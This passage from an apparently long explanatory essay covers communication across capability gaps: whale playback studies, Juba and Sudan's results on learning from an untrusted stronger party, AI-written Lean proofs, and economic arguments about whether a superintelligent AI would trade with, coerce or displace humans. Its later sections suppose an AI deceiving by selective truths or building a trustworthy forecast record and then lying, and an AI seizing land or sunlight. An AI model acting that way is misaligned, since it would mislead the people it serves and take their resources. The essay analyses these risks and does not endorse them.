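
In the plain code, eight days of calm, calm, rain, calm, storm, calm, fog and rain become 0000010011001001, which has eleven zeros and five ones. A long record would keep roughly that proportion, so an eavesdropper would soon see that it was not a series of coin tosses. The compressed code turns the same days into 00100111011010, which is two digits shorter and has seven zeros and seven ones. If each day's weather is independent of the last, every new digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before. Anyone with the table can still read the message, because no day's code is the beginning of another, but to an eavesdropper without the table the digits look just like coin tosses.

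The physicists Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended the point to radio waves and light in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. They calculated that the transmission carrying the most information for a given amount of energy has the spectrum of black-body radiation, the glow an ideal object gives off because of its temperature. An outsider could not tell the two apart. They call this a thought experiment, since they did not show how to build such a transmitter. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) objects that almost no stars or other luminous bodies are perfect black bodies, so a perfect one would look odd. A practical sender would also skip frequencies that travel badly through space, which would leave sharp edges in the spectrum, whereas natural sources fade gradually.

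Perfect compression is also impossible in general, as Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan explain in *Non-random structures in universal compression and the Fermi paradox* (2016). A message can't be compressed below the length of the shortest program that prints it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no method can find that length for every message. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first million-digit string that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan infer that real compressed messages can keep traces of order. The weather code would probably keep some, because rainy days tend to follow rainy days and the code doesn't use this pattern.

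Even an imperfectly compressed message can contain no pattern that anyone's tests can find. Gurzadyan and Allahverdyan demonstrated one of their tests on sequences they had made by mixing regular and random numbers, not on compressed messages. Finding a pattern would only suggest that somebody had sent a message, without revealing what it meant.

The noise argument mainly concerns eavesdroppers. A sender who wants strangers to understand can leave the repetition in. Lemarchand cites a 1973 principle of "anti-cryptography", under which a message should contain as few unknowns as possible. Bennett himself says that the more intelligent party has to put things in terms the other can understand.

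He then applies the argument to AI. He argues that a superintelligent machine would represent the world in such a compressed form that people would find its reasons as hard to read as a compressed signal. To guarantee that people could understand and control it, its makers might have to impair its thinking and give it humanlike compulsions and experiences. This step is weaker, because a compressed theory is often easier to teach than the facts it summarises. Newton's law of gravitation replaces long tables of planetary positions, yet students learn it in a few lessons, and a teacher can supply the mathematics they need to use it.

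*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that, in at least one restricted formal case, a space probe could not fully interpret the actions of a more capable alien AI, and so could not prove that the AI would react safely. But full interpretation is a very high standard, which people rarely meet even with each other. A theorem by Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan suggests that a weak party can get help from a strong one without a common language if the weak party can check the results.

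### Listening to whales

People know more and think better than animals, so they can use animal communication to test whether greater capability is enough for translation. Whales are a hard case because they live in surroundings very unlike ours and have no evident reason to cooperate, and Minsky made cooperation a condition of his argument.

Sperm whales exchange codas, short sequences of clicks. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* examined 8,719 codas from a clan in the Eastern Caribbean and found four features that whales can combine freely: the rhythm of the clicks, their tempo, changes in the gaps between clicks relative to earlier codas, and the addition of an extra click. The researchers call this system a "phonetic alphabet" and say it could in principle represent a large number of meanings, but that nobody knows what many codas are for. They compare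 it with musical notation, among other human systems, and a melody can combine notes in endless ways without referring to anything.

In 2025, the linguist Gašper Beguš and colleagues found that sperm whale clicks differ in their number of frequency peaks, and compared the two main patterns to the vowels "a" and "i". In a passage quoted in the sceptical forum post *How articulate are the whales*, they acknowledge that human vowels distinguish meanings, and that nobody has yet shown that codas, the whales' patterned series of clicks, refer to anything. Luke Rendell, a marine biologist with more than thirty years' experience studying sperm whales, calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense", because there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference.

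Human categories can also make whale sounds seem more familiar than they are. In *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication*, Mia Davitt transcribed codas into Western musical notation. The notation fitted their timing nearly as well as it fitted human rhythms, and much better than it fitted random ones. But it always implies a hierarchy of strong and weak beats, whether or not the whales hear one.

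People have had more success when they designed the code themselves. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* reports that researchers taught dolphins more than thirty words, which the dolphins could organise in sentences. This is better evidence of a shared code than anything yet found in whale sounds, though we can learn little from a small, human-designed vocabulary about what dolphins say to each other. Researchers have since focused more on the animals' own sounds.

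### Twenty minutes with a humpback

On 18 August 2021, a research team in Southeast Alaska recorded a clear "whup", which biologists think is a contact call, from a scattered group of nine humpback whales. The next day the team played the recording through an underwater speaker. In *Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence*, McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) report that a female known as Twain, who had been in the group the day before, stayed within about 100 metres of the boat for twenty minutes. The team played the call 38 times and recorded 36 whups from her. They recorded none in the twenty minutes before or after.

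The team played the first three broadcasts at random intervals and, after Twain's first reply, timed the rest to her calls. Observers on the upper deck, who did not know what the speaker was playing, recorded her behavior. She seemed engaged at first. Later she gave three wheezy or forced blows, which biologists take as a sign of excitement or agitation, before turning away and leaving.

To see whether the humpback whale Twain was taking turns, McCowan and colleagues compared the delay before each of her replies with the delay before the broadcast it followed. They counted the two as a match if the shorter delay was at least 41% of their sum. Matches were 9.9 times more likely while she was engaged than while she was agitated. They infer that Twain was intentionally coordinating her calls with the broadcasts.

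Peter Tyack, a marine biologist who was not part of the study, doubts this. He explains in Scientific American's *Can ‘Conversations’ with Whales Teach Us to Talk with Aliens?* that researchers have known since the 1980s that whales and many other animals time their calls to avoid overlapping with another caller. Twain may have been doing only that. The team was also adjusting its timing to hers, which may account for some of the matching. Neither point explains why she called only after the broadcasts began, but a whale that hears a contact call may simply answer it.

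The evidence that people have conversed with a whale comes from one whale and one recorded call. McCowan and colleagues acknowledge that they could change only the timing of the playback and that their speaker did not reproduce some low frequencies. On other days they had played fifteen whups from older recordings, and no whale had responded. The Conversation's *Are we really about to talk to whales* accepts that they showed such playback is possible but argues that they were not "conversing", because by that standard people have had more insightful conversations with other species for decades. Fred Sharpe, a member of the team, told Nautilus of a "mutual sense of being heard", but he could report only the human side.

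Nobody on the boat knew what the recorded call they played meant to Twain. It may have been the voice of a companion or even her own. The Safina Center's first-hand account, *“Conversing” With a Humpback Whale Named Twain*, compares the exchange to saying hello repeatedly and getting only hello back, and mentions signs of possible frustration. If the call meant that a companion was nearby, the team misinformed her for twenty minutes. A recording that meant danger or a lost calf could do more harm, and the people playing it might not find out until the whales reacted.

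McCowan and colleagues want future experiments to alter the sound of a call as well as its timing, almost in real time, in response to what the animal does. Researchers could then predict how a whale will respond to a particular change and test the prediction, which would give much better evidence of meaning than a pattern in recordings. They would also be playing whales calls that no whale has ever made, before anyone knows what ordinary calls mean.

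## What can a weak mind safely learn from a far stronger one?

Someone who meets a much more capable stranger may be unable to tell what the stranger's words mean or whether they are true. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan proved that, for a large class of questions, the weaker party can learn from the stronger one without a shared language or trust, provided it can test the answers well enough.

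In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagine an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts Bob on Earth. Alice has unlimited computing power and wants to help. Bob is an ordinary computer that can toss coins. He has to finish his work in polynomial time, meaning the time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. He can manage if the time grows with the cube of the size, since a problem twice as large then takes eight times as long. But he can't if the time doubles with every item added, because a hundred items would take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

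Alice and Bob could misunderstand each other without ever noticing. Suppose Alice's word for "left" means "right" to Bob, and "clockwise" and similar words are also swapped. Their conversation could still make perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan therefore judge the conversation by whether Bob gets what he came for, not by whether he understands Alice's words. He came for a correct yes or no to a question too hard for him, such as whether his computer has a virus.

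Alice counts as helpful if somebody with Bob's limits could get correct answers from her at least two-thirds of the time, whatever anyone had said to her before. This rules out an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer if it lands heads, and one who stops replying because a clumsy question offended her. Helpfulness in this sense is a strong assumption. The humpback whale Twain, for example, would not have met it, because Twain swam off after hearing the same call for twenty minutes.

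### Which questions Alice can answer

The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. One example is whether White can force a win in chess, on a board of any size, within as many moves as the board has squares. A computer can try every line of play in turn, erasing each before it starts the next. It never has to store much more than the line it is examining, but on a large board it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

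A computer can quickly convert any problem in PSPACE into one of the hardest problems in the class. If Alice will help Bob with those, one fixed method lets him solve any problem in PSPACE, whatever language she speaks. For problems outside PSPACE, such as deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop running, no method works with every helpful Alice. Whatever method Bob adopts, some possible Alice knows the answers and would give them to a listener who spoke her language, but would mislead Bob.

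So Alice can help Bob exactly when his problem lies in PSPACE, provided she is willing to answer the hardest questions there. If she helps with only one easier problem, she may know the answer without being able to prove it to him. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) gives the exact condition for such cases, which is roughly that anyone who can solve that problem must also be able to produce the proofs.

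### How a weak checker catches a powerful cheat

Computer scientists already knew that if Bob spoke Alice's language but did not trust her, he could learn from her the answers to problems in PSPACE, but not to problems beyond it. He does this through an interactive proof, an exchange of questions and answers that lets a weak checker become confident of a stronger party's claim.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if moving the dots of one, with its lines still attached, can make it match the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles are different graphs, although both have six lines and every dot lies on two of them. Anyone can see the difference here, but nobody knows a method that is sure to be fast for graphs with thousands of dots.

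Suppose Alice claims that two large graphs are different. Bob secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its dots at random and asks her which graph he started from. She can always tell if the graphs are different, but if they are the same, the shuffled drawing could equally well have come from either, so she can only guess, even with unlimited computing power. If they repeat this twenty times, her chance of guessing right every time is 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Bob can therefore be almost certain that the graphs differ, though he still doesn't know where.

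Similar tests exist for every problem in PSPACE, though most are more complicated. In outline, Bob turns the problem into a claim about a polynomial, an expression such as x² + 1, and tests Alice's replies at random numbers. Two different polynomials rarely have the same value. For instance, x² and 3x − 2 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. If Alice substitutes one for the other and Bob tests a random whole number from one to a million, he misses the switch only if he picks 1 or 2.

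### Trying one interpreter after another

Bob and Alice share no language, so Bob tries every possible interpreter, starting with the shortest. An interpreter is a program that turns his questions into signals for Alice and her signals into replies. With each one, he asks for an interactive proof that the answer is yes or that it is no. A wrong interpreter usually produces gibberish, which fails the test. If it happens to produce a plausible wrong answer, the test is as likely to catch it as a deliberate lie. Bob eventually reaches an interpreter that works because Alice is helpful, which by definition means that somebody could use her.

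He has to test more strictly than he would with one untrusted partner. If he tried 1,048,576 wrong interpreters and each had a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of fooling him, he would be fooled at least once about 63% of the time. Testing each interpreter for forty rounds would bring the total risk back below one in a million.

The method's weakness is the number of tries it can take. Suppose Alice answers only after she receives a password of 20 binary digits. Bob may need 1,048,576 tries. With 40 digits, he may need more than a trillion. This number doesn't grow with the size of Bob's question, so it counts as a constant in the theorem. But if the interpreter he needs is 1,000 binary digits long, about as much text as a short phone message, there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe.

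Juba and Sudan also show that Bob can't generally avoid such a search. If he could, every problem in PSPACE would have a fast solution using coin tosses, which hardly any computer scientist believes, and he would not need Alice. A bilingual go-between who knew both parties would be valuable because they could give Bob the interpreter and spare him the search.

### Sensing progress and guessing well

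Bob's interactive proof is one way to find out whether he is getting what he wants. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, call this ability sensing and extend the result to many other goals, and to helpers with no extraordinary power. Their main example is a computer that must print a picture on a printer whose format it does not know. It can try one format after another and check what comes out. If the printer works for some computer, it will eventually work for this one too. They compare such exchanges to Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "brick!" or "slab!" to an assistant and can see whether the right object arrives.

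Sensing lets Bob act on a guess and correct it later. Goldreich and colleagues argue that false guesses do only limited damage, whereas someone who waited for certainty would wait forever. That holds when a mistake only spoils a page. But people dealing with something powerful enough to flood a valley may not survive their first mistake, so knowing that the number of mistakes is finite helps them little. They need a way to sense trouble before they act on a guess.

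Good guesses can also shorten the search. Alice may have chosen her password because she thought it was obvious, just as a printer may require every file to start with the name of its format. If Bob assigns that password a probability of 1 in 100 and draws his guesses accordingly, he will need about a hundred tries on average.

Juba and Sudan's 2010 paper generalises this. Let Q(u) be the share of Alice's expected callers who use method u, and P(u) the chance that Bob gives to her expecting it. Their agreement is

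α = Σ min{P(u), Q(u)},

where the sum runs over all methods. Suppose Alice expects 60% of callers to open with counting and 40% with prime numbers, while Bob gives each of these 10% and puts the remaining 80% on pictures. The smaller figures are 10%, 10% and zero, so α is 0.2. If Alice serves her expected callers in average time T, Bob needs at most a fixed power of T/α. Even slight agreement therefore saves him from an exponential search, and with no agreement he has no guarantee at all.

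Minsky's argument that every searching mind will find arithmetic early would be a reason to expect some agreement. Juba and Sudan are more cautious, because they find no consensus on what counts as a natural way to communicate. But Bob doesn't have to settle the question, because he can divide his guesses equally between two rival theories. If either is right, the search takes only a constant factor longer than if he had used that theory alone.

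### Machine proofs that people can check but not follow

In 2026 mathematicians began to receive AI-written proofs that they could verify without understanding. They relied on Lean, a programming language in which the prover spells out every step so that a fairly small program can check it. The checker needs the entire proof and does not interact with the prover. Because people designed Lean, they don't have to decipher an unknown language, but they still have to confirm that the formal claim means what they think it means.

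On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted the result largely because the Lean code passed a computer check. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said the accompanying 166-page paper was "not written for humans" and, for the time being, did not teach his field much.

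The code and the paper also contained different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed. A reader who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

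Bastounis and colleagues found that an estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument still has to check it in the ordinary way.

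OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days later that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI reportedly withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

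Outsiders checked later results more carefully. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The physicists compared the formal statement with the original problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. The proof settles only the first half of the official problem.

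Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has also passed its formal check. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. The next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis. This made the check much easier, because people could read the short statement even though nobody could read the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but not the more general one that Alpöge says he has also proved.

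The reviewers took precautions that would suit any weak party checking the work of a stronger one. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. In Juba and Sudan's model, Bob can safely read whatever Alice sends, but a real message could contain harmful code or, for a human reader, skilful persuasion.

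None of this has yet produced much understanding. In December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understood the Riemann proof, and the institute that offers a million dollars for a proof had not decided whether to pay. Alpöge admits in a footnote, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's proof of a 1979 conjecture in computer science passed three separate checkers but had no documented full review by people.

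A verified answer is still useful. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian account of a Financial Times article, reports that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, although he doubts that anyone understands it. He can build on the theorem without understanding its proof. But mathematicians often value a proof mainly for its methods, which they can use on other problems, and they can't learn those methods from a certificate that the proof is correct. They may extract them later, since even the oldest of these proofs became public only in September.

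### Advice that Bob cannot test

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because people can state the question beforehand and a correct proof settles it. Much of what a weak party might want from a strong one does not meet both conditions.

In Juba and Sudan's model, Bob already knows what he wants. If Alice tells him he ought to want something else, he has no way to test that claim. He can check the facts she relies on and whether her advice contradicts his other aims. But two different sets of aims can each be consistent, and no interactive proof can show which he should adopt.

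Predictions are hard for Bob to check when he has to act before he can see whether they come true. Suppose Alice warns that a dam will fail in thirty years unless repairs start now. Bob could ask her to prove that the failure follows from a particular model of the dam, but even if her proof is correct, the model might leave out a crack in the foundations. Her record on earlier forecasts is some evidence, but it is weaker evidence if those forecasts were about the next day's weather. If Alice is deceptive, she could also forecast accurately for years and then lie about the dam.

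Alice can mislead Bob without saying anything false. If she wants him to buy a house, she can prove that the roof is sound and the wiring is new, and never mention that the cellar floods every spring. In the theorem, Bob chooses the question, which protects him from this. He loses much of that protection when Alice chooses what to talk about, or when he doesn't know enough to ask about floods. The wider the gap in knowledge, the more such questions he will miss, and better proofs of her claims won't help.

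OpenAI's October release raised a mild version of this problem. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it published the results it judged significant enough. Outsiders can calculate that the 372 groups of results amount to about 9% of the problems. But without a list of the failures, they can't tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at, even if every published proof is correct. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland asks the company to publish the unsolved problems too.

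## Would the more capable party gain anything by dealing with the other?

Juba and Sudan assumed that Alice wanted to help Bob. A much more capable party that didn't want to help would deal with a less capable one only if it got something in return. People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would bother with humans often say "we don't trade with ants". They mean that ants have nothing people want, and that if ants did, people would simply take it.

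Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the claim that ants have nothing to offer people is mostly wrong. People can take ants' food by force, but they can't force ants to work. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into a crack, or check a wall for rot. Farmers have used them against pests since about AD 400. Ants could also leave people's houses, so that people wouldn't need to poison them.

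### What a colony might charge

Grace estimates what ants would cost to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because ants might want more than they could get by foraging. She estimates their output from a colony of meat ants stripping a carcass. If the colony removes a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day. The same $5 would buy less than nine minutes of a person's time at $35 an hour, her figure for light cleaning.

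The estimate mixes two colonies of different sizes. The $5 a day feeds a million ants, but one meat ant colony cleared the 70 grams a day, and Grace doesn't say how big that colony was. At 2 milligrams each, 70 grams would feed 35,000 ants for a day. If the colony lived on the carcass alone, it had roughly that many ants, and feeding it at her rate would cost only about 18 cents a day. A million ants clearing food at the same pace would remove 2 kilograms a day, enough for forty such cafeterias. A colony with other sources of food could be larger and so cost more to feed, but the cost would reach $5 a day only if it had a million ants.

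Correcting the mismatch therefore probably helps Grace's case, although crumbs scattered across a floor are harder to find than a carcass, and few cafeterias want ants near the food. Her figures are guesses, but ants could plausibly do some jobs for less than people charge.

Grace argues that people don't hire ants because nobody can tell ants what to do or that they will be paid for it. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. She thinks very little language would be enough to trade, since people and ants would both gain if people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

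Several readers replied that she overstates the importance of communication. Ants that understood the offer of a cleaning job would still have to plan the work, notice when the floor was clean and find the bin if someone had moved it. They might also take the honey and come back a week later. The objection about ability is convincing for the cafeteria but not for leaving a house, which takes hardly any planning. The objection that the ants might break the deal applies to both.

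### Comparative advantage

A party that does every job better than another can still gain by trading with it. The economist David Ricardo explained why in the early nineteenth century with his law of comparative advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the law with two imaginary countries in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

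| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Buns given up for each hotdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 2.25 |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1.5 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the six hours it needs to make ten hotdogs, it could make 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both gain if Sylvania trades hotdogs for Freedonia's buns at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog.

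Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania instead makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania can swap 15 hotdogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Both then have what they wanted, Freedonia after 25 hours of work and Sylvania after 45.

The stronger party may well gain from dealing with a weaker one that is worse at everything, but the weaker one can't count on living well as a result. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can), points out that comparative advantage determines which party should do which task but not what anyone gets paid.

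### How the weaker side can still lose

Sylvania can't lose in this example, because it can always stop trading and go back to working 50 hours for itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* stresses that Ricardo's reasoning depends on this freedom to refuse. Horses never had that freedom, and their owners decided whether to keep feeding them.

A worker's upkeep can cost more than its output is worth. If a lorry can do a horse's daily haulage for $2, nobody will pay more than $2 for the horse's work, and an owner who spends $5 a day on hay loses money. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the American horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million.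 The commenter suggests that people keep horses now because they enjoy riding.

Human workers could face the same problem. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, a person's wage approaches the amount that the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. If that amount were $3 a day, the person would earn about $3 a day, however hard they worked. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages might fall below what people need to live on. The essay *What about the horses* responds to critics of its author's earlier claim that AI would not make human labour worthless. Barnett, one of those critics, largely accepts the claim, which is compatible with wages too low to pay for food.

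AI workers are also much quicker to produce. A comment on *What about the horses* estimates that a new human worker takes about twenty years and $300,000 to raise and train, while a new AI worker takes about twenty minutes. A person who is better suited to a job than today's AI may therefore soon compete with many copies of it.

The weaker party's land or energy can also be worth more than its labour. If a village produces $60 worth of goods a day on a field where the stronger party's machines could produce $100 worth, the stronger party gains by taking the field, unless removing the villagers costs too much. Yudkowsky's example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than their land. The two sides were equally intelligent, so the example is evidence only about unequal power, though the same calculation applies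 when intelligence differs.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. For an AI that could capture all of it, sparing Earth's share would be like Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, giving away $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. To buy the sunlight from the AI, people would have to offer something worth more than what the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky grants that the AI could easily spare the light if it wanted to. If he is right, people's survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them, and if it cared even slightly, how little it would give up would help them.

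Finally, taking can be cheaper than trading when the stronger party is able to force the weaker one to work, as people did with horses but can't do with ants. If the stronger party can buy $10 worth of work for $4, it gains $6. If it can instead force the same people to do $9 worth of work by spending $5 on guards, it gains only $4, so trade is better. But if the guards cost $1, it gains $8 by force and has no selfish reason to pay the workers. The weaker party can therefore become worse off because the stronger party gets better at coercion, even if the weaker party's work is as valuable as before.

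### What people might still offer an AI

Grace thinks the comparison with ants fails for AI because AI systems can talk to people. She concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that AI lacks. Humans would then be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to people. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and she expects that people might remain useful in various niches for a while.

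She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it. One reader imagined ants that would leave for $1 when poisoning them would cost $20. But this is a weak bargaining position. Another reader replied that people would treat such an offer as extortion, at least if the ants were clever enough to be blamed for moving in. Humans also could not get out of the way of an AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth.

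Economists have suggested several reasons people might keep their niches for longer. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports his view that much of what people do now may never be worth automating, because computing power would have more important uses. People would then still have work, but the value of computing power would still limit their wages.

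*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. Things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take far more computing power than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Some essential physical jobs might therefore stay with people for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing. Better robots could shorten that time.

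People might also be valuable for making others work well together. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), another economic model, a person can out-earn an AI that far exceeds humans in every skill if the person's advantage in coordination is valuable enough. In one simulation, human coordinators moved from human teams to AI teams as AI improved and kept their jobs. People who were better at the work itself but worse at coordinating lost their jobs. Wages fell for both groups.

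These are models of labour markets, where employers have to pay people to work. They are useful for judging whether AI might want to hire people, but they can't settle whether a powerful AI would respect people's right to refuse.

Another reader of Grace's essay accepted, for the sake of argument, that people could talk to ants easily and that ants would keep their bargains. The reader argued that trade would still fail if people could build machines that did the same jobs with fewer resources, or engineer ants that ate less and asked for a smaller share. The reader thinks some technology could likewise do anything a human can do with fewer resources. That may be true eventually, but nobody has built such technology for every job, and communicating with such a machine would also take resources. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares human help to a toddler's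 offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients, which a parent might well turn down even if the toddler worked for nothing.

### Relations between people and animals

Communication doesn't always lead to trade. As one reader of Grace's essay pointed out, people can communicate with dogs, which understand rewards, yet they rarely bargain with them. A dog that stars in films may earn its trainer millions and receive only a biscuit in return. When dogs misbehave, people have alternatives to trade, such as breeding more obedient ones.

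| Relation | Animal example | What people want | What the animal's fate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Macaques in Bali that return stolen belongings for food | Their belongings | Having something people want, and being able to run away |
| Domestication | Dogs, which people bred from wolves | Company, guarding, hunting | Staying useful or lovable to people |
| Use | Monkeys in medical research | Information | Laws, and the price of alternatives |
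| Indifference | Ants under a new car park | Nothing from the ants | Where people happen to build |
| Predation | Passenger pigeons, which people hunted to extinction | Meat | Escaping, or hunters who want prey next year |
| Care | Kiwis, which conservationists protect by training dogs to avoid them | The birds' survival | People's continued interest |

The macaques come closest to trade because they can refuse an offer and keep the sunglasses they stole, though this could also be called ransom. Honeybees are harder to classify. Beekeepers house and feed them and take their honey in return, so some people call it a trade. But beekeepers also breed the bees, move the hives, replace the honey with cheap syrup and kill queens whose colonies are hard to manage. The bees did not agree to any of this. Domestication seems a better description, even though both sides benefit.

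Usefulness can protect a species without doing much for its members. There are billions of chickens because people eat them, and many live for only a few weeks in crowded sheds. Wolves are much rarer than dogs but make more of their own decisions. Even if humans remained useful to a superintelligent AI, it would matter a great deal what the AI used them for and whether they could refuse.

### What extraterrestrials might want

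In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011), Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman sorted possible encounters by whether they would help humanity, harm it or make little difference. Many of their scenarios resemble the ways people deal with animals, except for those involving accidental harm or societies that deliberately keep their distance.

Friendly extraterrestrials might discuss mathematics with us, warn us how to avoid a catastrophe, or help with hunger and disease. Others might pass by almost unnoticed, like a scuba diver photographing a sea anemone. In one neutral scenario, the visitors are refugees who need our help and become a mild nuisance. Selfish societies might eat us, enslave us, keep us as pets, sell us their products or have us mine for them. Baum and colleagues note that being drawn into another society's economy could be good or bad for us,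 depending on that society's methods.

Baum and colleagues think a society that can cross interstellar space is unlikely to want humans for food or labour, because it has probably already met those needs with machines and synthetic products. It might also be unable to digest us, since its biology could depend on the mirror-image forms of our molecules. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that humans might be of interest for some rare talent they don't know they have, just as people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses.

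Baum and colleagues also argue that an extraterrestrial society is unlikely to destroy us for resources. If exponential growth across the galaxy were sustainable, some society would probably have spread everywhere by now, and we would have seen it. The societies that last may be ones that learned to limit their growth. This is reassuring only up to a point, because we may have seen no one simply because no one is nearby. Baum and colleagues also allow for a society that expands as fast as it sustainably can and takes whatever is in its way.

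The least familiar case that Baum and colleagues describe is a society that harms us on ethical grounds. They call a society selfish if it values only its own lives or welfare for their own sake, and universalist if it values such things equally wherever they occur. A universalist society has no bias against humans, but if it wants as many lives as possible, it might destroy us and use our resources to support a larger number of others. One that values ecosystems might remove us to save the rest of life on Earth. One that values civilisations might attack us early, before our expansion could threaten the others. Baum and colleagues therefore advise people to limit greenhouse gas emissions, because a distant observer could see the change in the atmosphere, though there are better reasons to limit them.

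People already kill some animals without gaining anything for themselves. In New Zealand, conservationists kill stoats because stoats eat young kiwis. The conservationists need not dislike stoats, but their concern for wildlife is as dangerous to stoats as hunting for food would be.

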